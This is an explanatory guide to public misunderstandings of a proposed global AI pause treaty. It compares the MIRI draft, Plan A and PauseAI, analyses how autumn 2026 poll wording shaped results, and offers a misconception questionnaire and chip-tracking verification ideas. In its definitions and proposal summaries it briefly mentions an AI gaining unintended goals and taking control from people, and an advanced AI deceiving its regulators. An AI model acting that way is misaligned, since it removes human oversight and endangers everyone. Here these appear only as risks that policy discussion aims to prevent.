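# Explaining a global AI pause treaty to the public: common misunderstandings, how to correct them, and what changes minds

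## What a global AI pause is and who has proposed one

A global AI pause is a proposed agreement among many states to halt the development of more powerful artificial intelligence and to police the halt together. No such agreement is in force. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and chief executives have argued over whether there should be one, and over several weaker measures that are also called pauses.

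### The terms

A *pause* halts or strictly limits the development of AI systems more capable than existing ones, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met. For example, a pause could ban training any model stronger than today's best until 2030.

A *pause treaty* is an agreement between states that requires all its parties to pause and provides for verification, meaning inspections, chip tracking and other ways to check each other's compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of such a treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states.

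A *unilateral pause* is a pause by one country or company that does not depend on others doing the same. For example, in November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed training its next model without waiting for its rivals to pause.

A *threat model* describes a danger, who or what causes it, and the steps that lead to harm. In one, a terrorist uses an obedient AI to design a virus and then releases it. In another, an AI acquires goals its makers did not intend and becomes powerful enough to take control away from people.

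*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. A program that was better than every mathematician at math but worse than a competent lawyer at legal work would not qualify.

*Training* builds a model's abilities, and *inference* is running the finished model for users. A company may spend months training a chatbot, and every answer the chatbot then gives a customer is inference. The distinction matters because a halt to training can allow inference to continue.

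A *compute threshold* is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the amount used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

### From a six-month letter to a draft treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked AI companies to pause these experiments for six months, and thousands of scientists, businesspeople and public figures signed it.

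Later that year Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing among forecasters, activists and people who study threats to humanity's survival. According to *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the debate, all the participants thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world. But they disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, and whether it would help.

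The proposals were similar in outline. Governments would ban models above some threshold, such as those trained with more compute than GPT-4, which was OpenAI's strongest model at the time. They would monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that didn't join. Smaller models would remain legal, perhaps under a regulator.

Beyond that, the participants disagreed. The organisers could not find one person to defend the plain six-month pause, although many of those present had signed the letter. Most thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. Another worry was "compute overhang". Chips would keep improving during the pause, and once it ended the companies would use all the new hardware at once, causing a sudden jump in progress that might otherwise have been gradual.

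Some preferred a "surgical" pause, starting just before AI became dangerous, because research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, goes better with advanced models to experiment on. The pause could then last about as long as the leader's head start over its rivals. David Manheim wanted to pause until governments had built a monitoring agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, which some people favor because they expect an advanced AI to deceive its regulators or to be dangerous even during testing. Nora Belrose opposed all of these proposals. She predicted that illegal laboratories would spring up, that the least careful researchers would move to countries outside the pause, and that relations between those countries and the ones taking part would turn hostile. Matthew Barnett objected that a pause might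 never end, citing the ban on above-ground nuclear tests as one of several supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent.

Manheim wrote afterwards that his biggest surprise was "how misleading the terms being used were". He thought many opponents had been arguing against something supporters were not suggesting.

Some later proposals specified more exactly when a pause would end. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people according to Scher and colleagues, set conditions instead of a time limit. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, a narrower target than "giant experiments" in general, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it.

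A month later Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published their draft agreement to show what such a prohibition could look like. It would limit training and some research, and it might stay in force for decades. They concede that the political will for it does not exist. They also list its drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the loss of the American lead in the technology, and some added risk of authoritarian abuse, though they judge that risk smaller than on the present course.

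In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, known for its earlier forecast *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed story in which the American and Chinese governments act together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan tentatively and does not predict that it will happen. When a reader argued for something harsher, the group replied that Plan S, a stricter alternative in the same document, "might even be better than Plan A".

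AI company employees also published a letter in July, titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The campaigner Andrea Miotti went further that month in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urging governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

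### Four things that people call a pause

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a report that said a worldwide slowdown of cutting-edge AI would "likely" be a good thing and warned that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead. The Straits Times ran the story under the headline *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). A reader who saw only that headline would have been puzzled in November, when Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". The reversal is smaller than it looks because "pause" now covers four arrangements that differ in who has to obey.

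Sometimes a company halts its own training. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in August 2026 that it had suspended one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the initial training stage of its next model from November to January, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by then. He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Such a halt does not bind anyone else, and it may also be partial. Anthropic's smaller internal research continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a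 "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

A national law would bind every company in one country. Amodei wants Congress to give the US government the power to halt development of any model that becomes too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also wants developers to be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to train the next one, to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. Neither rule would apply to companies in China.

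In a coordinated slowdown, companies and friendly governments agree on a speed. Amodei proposed one in his September essay, with three steps: independent evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he clarified that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. A slowdown like this would only delay stronger models, so it is not a pause in the strict sense, although many people call it one.

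A treaty would bind states, and through them every developer on their territory. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in June that a real pause would require several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. The MIRI draft and Plan A are proposals of this kind.

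A person can consistently support some of these and oppose others. Amodei has ordered the first kind of halt, asks Congress for a law, and promotes the slowdown, but thinks a general stop would be a mistake. Whether he supports a pause depends on which of the four is meant.

### Where governments stand

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of accidents, which is far short of limiting what anyone may build. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached this agreement in Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely. Both include a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, a next meeting in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents.

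The Chinese and White House texts differ in one term. The Chinese text has "AI" where the White House has "super intelligence", which can mislead because it is Trump's preferred name for all artificial intelligence. The White House says the two leaders agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore a conversation about AI in general, not a negotiation over superintelligence as the MIRI authors and the signatories of the 2025 statement use the term.

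Describing the agenda on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement concerns how AI is used and doesn't restrict its development. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi's reported remarks concern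 security risks and human control, and do not amount to a call for a halt.

At home, the American government has relied on promises. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. Congress may go further. The Business Times considers safety legislation more likely because of Democratic victories in the November midterm elections.

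Britain is pressing for an international agreement on AI, but its proposed guardrails do not include a halt. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human involvement. He wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" at its November 2027 summit, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists his four guardrails: people keep control of AI systems and can intervene, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI is used for good and kept from bad actors. As evidence, Burnham cited a letter from staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.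 They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act.

Other leaders have said similar things. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, continued to call for guardrails in September after Trump rejected joint restraint in a speech, according to AAP News' *'Wait and see'*. Leaders at the United Nations appealed for pacing and coordination that month. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed their appeals, but in his *Statement* (2026) he asked for practical solutions to follow.

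### Misconceptions and disputes

Many different proposals are called an AI pause, so people disagree about pausing AI for two different reasons, and anyone explaining the idea has to treat them differently.

A *misconception* is a belief about a proposal that its text shows to be false. For example, it is a misconception that the MIRI agreement would take away the chatbots people already use, because Scher and colleagues wrote the draft to stop new large-scale training while people keep their access to current, safe applications. Whether a belief is a misconception depends on the proposal, so someone who believes that "the pause" would last six months is right about the 2023 letter but wrong about the MIRI draft.

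A *dispute* is a disagreement about forecasts or values that the text of a proposal cannot settle. Amodei believes companies can build more powerful AI safely if they take enough care and slow down at the hardest stretch. Scher and colleagues believe developers are not on track to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives, and that the only acceptable course is to prevent its creation until alignment is solved. Both sides could fully understand the draft agreement and still disagree, because they differ over how future machines will behave and how well their makers will understand them. Manheim concluded from the 2023 debate that the great majority of the differences were about predictions like these and few were about values. In his account, people who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and he thought most of those who expected it to go badly were open to evidence that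 a given system was safe.

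## Finding out what an audience already believes

People misunderstand a pause treaty in different ways, and each misunderstanding needs a different correction. One listener may think the treaty would switch off ChatGPT, while another may think it would end after six months. Both may say only that they oppose "the pause", so a speaker has to ask what they think it is.

The best time to ask people what they believe is before explaining anything to them. People who have just heard a talk can repeat its phrases, which shows what they remember rather than what they believed beforehand.

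Opinion polls from September and October 2026 can't replace this step. Pollsters asked thousands of people about slowing or pausing AI, but they measured whether people wanted a pause, not what they thought a pause was. One person who said yes may have pictured OpenAI suspending some training for two weeks, while another may have pictured a worldwide ban with inspectors.

### What the autumn 2026 polls asked

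The London research firm Public First ran the largest of these polls for the news organization Politico. It questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six countries from 13 to 15 September, with a stated margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Respondents could say that AI is already advanced enough and developers should pause further work to reduce the risks, or that developers should continue because more powerful AI would bring significant benefits. Depending on the country, 45.1% to 50.8% chose the pause and 30.6% to 39.8% chose to continue. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* gives the French result as 48.3% to 33.4%, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports the American result.

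Four other polls covered only the United States. Quinnipiac University published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll YouGov ran for the network. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, that asked about the speed of AI development. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, that asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

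| Poll | Who answered, and when | What they judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico, from Blaze Media | 2,064 US adults, 13–15 September | Whether to pause further development or continue it | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September | What AI companies in the US should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down, 14% keep the same pace, 5% go faster |
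| YouGov for CBS News | 2,051 US adults, 16–18 September | Whether to stop AI development or change its speed | Most would slow it down, very few would stop it completely |
| AP-NORC, from Fortune | US adults, published 8 October | How fast AI is developing | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| Data for Progress, from Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely US voters, published 9 September | The Sanders–Casar bill | 68% support, 25% oppose |

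None of these results measures support for a treaty. Quinnipiac asked what companies in the United States should do, and the Sanders–Casar bill is national legislation, so in both cases people were judging a unilateral pause. Public First's two options, as the press described them, did not specify who would have to stop.

Public First asked a separate question about other countries, but it wasn't about a treaty either. It asked whether people would accept their own country falling behind others in AI if it developed the technology more responsibly and safely. According to Clubic, 42.6% of the French would accept this and 40.2% would not, while about 53% of Britons and Canadians would. Nearly half of the Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 said the United States should not fall behind, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. In this question other countries carry on developing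 AI, whereas under a treaty every party would stop. Citing the answers as opposition to a treaty therefore confuses a treaty with a unilateral pause. A Trump voter who refuses to fall behind China, for example, could still support an agreement that stopped China too.

Public First's pause option also combined two claims, that AI is already good enough and that pausing would reduce the risks. A doctor who wants much better diagnostic software but fears an AI that nobody can control would agree with only the second. The poll can't show how many respondents chose the option while agreeing with only one of the claims.

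The Data for Progress result has the same problem on a larger scale. Respondents gave a single verdict on two measures, a temporary pause and a permanent ban, so someone who wanted only the ban had no way to say so. They were also judging a short description. Sanders announced the legislation on 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and Data for Progress published its results six days later. Sanders and Casar did not unveil the bill itself until 23 September, as Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports. The 68% support is good evidence that the idea appeals to voters of both parties, since 63% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats supported it, but it doesn't show whether they knew what the bill would do.

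AP-NORC's 64% is the easiest figure to misuse because the poll question was not about any policy. People who say AI is developing too fast might want safety tests, a slowdown or a treaty, and some may want nothing in particular.

### How the answer options change the result

In mid-September, 48% of Americans in a Public First poll chose a pause. At the end of the month, only 30% in a Quinnipiac poll chose to stop. Public opinion probably didn't change that much in two weeks, and the gap more likely comes from the options offered. Public First offered two policies, while Quinnipiac offered four, including slowing down.

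A rough comparison with Public First's poll suggests that the 47% who chose "slow down" in Quinnipiac's poll may have come from all sides, including many who would otherwise have been undecided. Quinnipiac's share for stopping was 18 points lower than Public First's. Its share for carrying on at the same pace or faster was 19%, 12 points below Public First's 31% for continuing. About 4% gave Quinnipiac no answer, 18 points below Public First's "don't know" share. These differences add up to 48 points, close to the share that chose to slow down.

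This evidence is only suggestive because the two polls differed in other ways. "Stop" sounds harsher than "pause", for instance, and Quinnipiac's question named American companies. To isolate the effect of the middle option, a pollster would have to offer "slow down" to a random half of one sample and keep everything else the same.

Older polls show how much the answer options matter. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. A voter who wanted a total halt and one who only wanted more testing would both have picked that answer. The pollsters also warn that the wording and order of questions can influence results.

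In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% preferred to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The 72% could include people with very different policies in mind.

People often support several policies when a survey lets them. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. These shares total well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both, although development can't be slow and paused at the same time. They may have wanted caution and accepted any policy that seemed to offer it, or they may have hoped for a pause first and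 slow development afterwards. The institute campaigns for such limits, so it is worth checking its questions before quoting its totals.

Offering "not sure" as an answer also affects the results. When Pew Research Center did so in a February 2026 question about the pace of AI, 16% chose it (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Another 63% said "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". AP-NORC's three answers in October add up to 99%, so almost no one was recorded as undecided. Its share for "too fast" was nearly the same as Pew's, but more people called the pace right or too slow. Undecided people may choose those answers when "not sure" isn't offered, although opinion may also have changed in the eight eventful months between the polls. In a poll for The Economist during that period, YouGov (2026) found that 22% thought the pace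 about right and 1% thought it too slow.

Supporters and opponents of a pause can both misuse these figures. A supporter who adds Quinnipiac's 30% to its 47% to claim that 77% of Americans want a pause is counting people who chose a different answer. An opponent may cite the CBS News headline, which says Americans want to slow development "but not stop it", as proof that the public rejects a pause treaty. But stopping AI completely could mean switching off products people already use, which the MIRI draft would leave running. An honest quotation of any of these polls gives the options along with the percentage, as in "30% chose to stop, when they could also have chosen to slow down."

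### How "about half" became "a majority"

Some news outlets misreported the Public First poll. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* told Romanian readers that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted to suspend AI development. The article later gave the actual range, from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Dnews' *Ο φόβος για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη σαρώνει τον πλανήτη* made the same mistake in Greek. Britain was the only country where more than half chose the pause, and with a margin of error of 2.2 points, the true share there could easily be just under half.

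The mistake probably came from a translator dropping the word "relative". Another Greek version, To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), uses a phrase that means "relative majorities", which Americans call pluralities. The pause got more votes than any other answer, but usually less than half.

Other outlets reported the result correctly. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) told Romanian readers that almost half of respondents supported a pause. Politico itself wrote that "nearly half" of Americans supported one, in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

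More than half of the poll's respondents in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but a pause did not get majority support in every country. Someone can see such a risk and still want development to continue, perhaps because they expect researchers to reduce it or think a pause would fail. A speaker who says that most people want a pause because they fear extinction is confusing these two results.

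### How many people think of extinction unprompted

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public about threats to human survival, has measured awareness of extinction risk from AI with an open question. It asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years, from most to least probable. It counts people as aware if they name AI or something similar, such as "robots" or "computers", but does not accept "technology".

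By this measure, awareness was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. ("Xrisk" is short for existential risk.) The Observatory recruited 300 American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

The Observatory expresses doubt that the 34% means much on its own, because the method is rough, some participants did not take every question seriously, and some answers contradicted themselves. It expresses more confidence that awareness is rising, and the figures support this. If the samples had been random, chance would rarely have produced a gap of more than about seven points between two groups of 300, and the latest rise was ten points. But people who do online studies for pay are not a random sample of Americans,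 so the title's claim about "the US public" goes too far.

"Aware" is also a misleading label. Someone who has read all about the danger from AI but thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are each more likely to cause extinction would list those three and count as unaware. The series measures how many people name AI, unprompted, among the three most likely causes of extinction.

Open and closed questions give very different impressions of what people fear. When Public First named the danger and asked people to rate it, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, about twice the Observatory's share. Calling a risk moderate is easier than ranking it in the top three, but many people who express this fear when a pollster suggests it still may not bring it up themselves. Writing about the earlier figure of 24%, Otto thought a majority was still unlikely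 to support regulation aimed specifically at extinction, but he noted that people often supported a government-mandated pause, including some whom the Observatory had counted as unaware.

A speaker should also find out which danger an audience has in mind. Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. So a talk that opens with a machine escaping its makers' control may not address the danger that most of the audience is more worried about.

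Many people have probably given little thought to what an AI pause treaty would contain, even if they have a firm opinion about the pace of AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. The poll was conducted for an organization launched that month by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against. Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among 13 issues they said they cared about.

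### A short questionnaire

No published survey appears to have asked people what a pause treaty would forbid, or tested their knowledge of a particular draft. So nobody knows how common each misconception is. Manheim's complaint about misleading terms came from a debate among specialists, and the general public may make different mistakes. Until someone runs such a survey, people explaining a treaty have to ask their own audiences what they think it would do.

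The questionnaire below takes a few minutes. It uses the MIRI draft, but the same design works for any proposal with a published text. It starts with one open question:

*What would this treaty forbid? If you have not heard of it, write what you would expect.*

This question has to come first and on its own page, because the statements that follow reveal much of the treaty's content. At a live event, people should write their answers down, because if the speaker asks for them aloud, the first confident answer may shape the rest.

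Next come eight statements, which people mark as true, false or don't know. They see only the statements.

| Statement | Correct answer | What a mistake may mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies would have to switch off the chatbots people use today. | False | The person thinks the treaty bans using AI as well as training it. |
| 2. The treaty would limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model. | True | The person may expect a general promise to be careful, or a ban on all AI. |
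| 3. The treaty would expire after six months. | False | The person has the 2023 letter in mind. |
| 4. The treaty would restrict some AI research. | True | The person thinks it covers only large training runs. |
| 5. The United States and China would lead the countries taking part. | True | The person is picturing a unilateral pause. |
| 6. Countries would have to take each other's word that they were complying. | False | The person does not know about verification. |
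| 7. The treaty could stay in force for decades. | True | The person expects a short break. |
| 8. According to its authors, the treaty would not cost people any of AI's benefits. | False | The person thinks its supporters see no drawbacks. |

Some of the false statements make the treaty sound harsher than it is, and others make it sound milder. Opponents are more likely to believe statement 1 and supporters statement 8, so the list can reveal mistakes on both sides. Statements 3 and 7 contradict each other, and anyone who accepts both is probably guessing or agreeing with everything. "Don't know" is included because Pew's figures show that many people will choose it if they can, and without it their guesses would look like misconceptions.

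Before reading the open answers, whoever runs the questionnaire should decide how to sort them, as the Observatory did with "robots" and "technology". A simple scheme records what the person thinks the treaty would stop (training, everyday use, or all AI), who would have to obey, and for how long. An answer such as "it would shut down AI" might refer to existing chatbots or only to new models, so it belongs in a separate group for unclear answers unless there is time to ask the person what they meant. It also helps if two people sort the answers separately and then compare, because their disagreements show where the rules are vague.

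The treaty's text must show whether each statement on the questionnaire is true or false. "A pause would let China win" and "a pause would save humanity" are forecasts, so they do not belong on the list. Marking either one true or false would count people as misinformed for disagreeing with whoever wrote the questionnaire.

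## Writing down what a treaty would stop and what it would leave alone

Proposals for a pause treaty differ widely in what they would stop. One would make it illegal for a company to train a new model as large as DeepSeek-R1, while another would let companies keep building stronger models into the mid-2030s.

Three proposals show the range of formats. The MIRI agreement is a draft treaty of fifteen articles. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year story with supplements on how its deal would work. PauseAI, an international campaign group, sets out its proposal on a short web page.

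### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues sort training runs by how much computation they use. Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show its code and data to an international agency, use only training methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model without permission.

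A company couldn't get around the ceiling by further training a model it already had, because that counts as post-training, which has a limit of 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. According to the paper, governments couldn't stop people from using those models but could stop them from making large changes to them.

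The draft also restricts research, because a better training method can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computation. The restrictions cover new ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips. Funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research would also be illegal. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal, and the agency could let a medical or self-driving car project exceed the training ceiling.

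Existing chatbots could keep running only if inspectors can tell what the chips are doing. Otherwise the owner would have to switch the chips off. The authors think chips would probably need constant on-site monitoring, or would have to stay off until remote monitoring is ready. A supporter who promises that nobody would lose access to a chatbot is therefore promising too much. It would be more accurate to say, "You could keep using today's chatbots if inspectors can check the computers they run on."

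The authors want every country to join eventually, with the United States and China in charge. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. The agreement has no expiry date. Its articles don't list conditions for ending it, but the authors suggest some elsewhere in their paper, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and strong controls on misuse. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

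If a country broke the rules, the Executive Council, which would start with only the United States and China, could demand extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the country's AI project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or attack the data center. The same applies to countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues consider this threat central to the agreement, so an explanation that leaves it out is misleading, even if airstrikes are awkward to mention at a public talk.

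Anyone quoting a treaty article should check which version it comes from. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a very similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in which the agency has a different name.

### Plan A

Plan A would also put the United States and China in charge, but it would not be a pause for most of its duration. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan's authors think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan but speaks only for himself, summarizes its terms in detail in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

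In his account, the two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips and move nearly all existing ones to licensed data centers, where each government can audit the other. From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek train stronger models there, up to a capability limit that both governments raise at the same rate. The actual pause comes in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Companies then stop training stronger models, and the AIs work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centers.

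Plan A is less definite than the MIRI draft about what would be illegal. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, gives its principles as buying time, preventing intelligence explosions (runaway processes in which AIs build ever better AIs) and making research transparent. The governments would watch each other's research to decide what else to prohibit. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the plan on what would happen if one of them disliked something: "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is not a procedure for making decisions. If China wanted to ban an experiment and the United States didn't, they would have no agreed way to settle it.

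Other countries would follow the rules in return for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but they would have little say. Alexander thinks the plan could work without them, because no other country can do much with AI on its own. As for cheating, *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* reports that the two sides would disable or destroy hardware if the deal collapsed.

The story ends with superintelligence in 2040, although Alexander would wait until 2100 if trustworthy AIs advised it. Before that, humans give AIs final control over things like nuclear weapons, once they are very certain that the AIs are aligned. Many listeners would want to know this before judging the plan. They might also be surprised by how fast life changes during the "slowdown". According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Alexander describes economic growth of over 100% in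 some years, and only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s.

### PauseAI's proposal

PauseAI (2024) would ban training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless someone can guarantee their safety. A model counts as more powerful if it has more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, or if people expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

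Developers would need an international agency's approval for smaller training runs too, perhaps those for models with over a billion parameters. PauseAI compares the agency to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It would also test models for dangerous capabilities before developers could release them. The training ban doesn't cover narrow AI, such as software that recognizes cancer in images.

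PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign the treaty. It also wants individual countries, especially the United States, to pause unilaterally now.

The pause would end when people know how to build these systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI accepts that this may never happen. Its page lists no penalty for a country that cheats, and doesn't explain whether models that companies have already released would need the agency's approval. A speaker who is asked whether PauseAI's treaty would affect today's ChatGPT can answer that the page doesn't make this clear.

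All three proposals aim to prevent a superintelligence that nobody can control, but Plan A depends on AIs to solve alignment, and the MIRI authors doubt that people can rely on them for that.

| | MIRI agreement | Plan A | PauseAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Training above 10^24 FLOP, post-training above 10^23 FLOP, some AI research | Intelligence explosions, models above a limit that rises over time, anything else the two governments agree to ban | Training general AI more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee of safety |
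| Monitored | Training above 10^22 FLOP, chip factories, clusters larger than 16 H100 chips, some researchers | Nearly all AI chips, AI research | Training above a certain size, new releases, AI chips |
| May continue | Existing models if inspectors can check the chips, narrow AI, small training runs | Using AI and training stronger models in licensed data centers | Narrow AI, smaller general models with approval. Unclear for models already released |
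| Who must join | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible | The United States and China, with others as near-powerless members | All UN members |
| How long it lasts | No time limit | Until about 2040 | No time limit |
| What ends it | Not fixed. The authors suggest success in alignment research and controls on misuse | Great confidence that AIs are aligned | Knowing how to build such AI safely and control it democratically |
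| What happens to a violator | More monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, and finally sabotage or military force | The two sides disable or destroy hardware if the deal collapses | No penalty named |

### How countries would check on each other

All three proposals rely on tracking AI chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, which are expensive and hard to make, so governments can track them more easily than ideas. The MIRI draft explains how the tracking methods would fit together, while PauseAI only lists possible methods, from energy monitoring to factory inspections.

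Authorities would start by finding the chips. Owners would have to report every large cluster, and governments would compare the reports with sales records. The biggest sites are hard to hide. One H100, the Nvidia chip that MIRI uses as a unit of measurement, consumes 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses about as much power as a small city. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and the waste heat. Public information about these sites is often incomplete, and FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as an existing tool for checking on them.

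Smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100 chips, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They also believe smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that 98.5% of all AI chips could be found.

Next, owners would bring their chips to sites that inspectors can visit. Under the MIRI draft, very large data centers could stay where they are, while smaller clusters would move to shared facilities. Owners would still own their chips and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. To move a chip, they would need approval and at least 14 days' notice. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center. This is easier than it sounds because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about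 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

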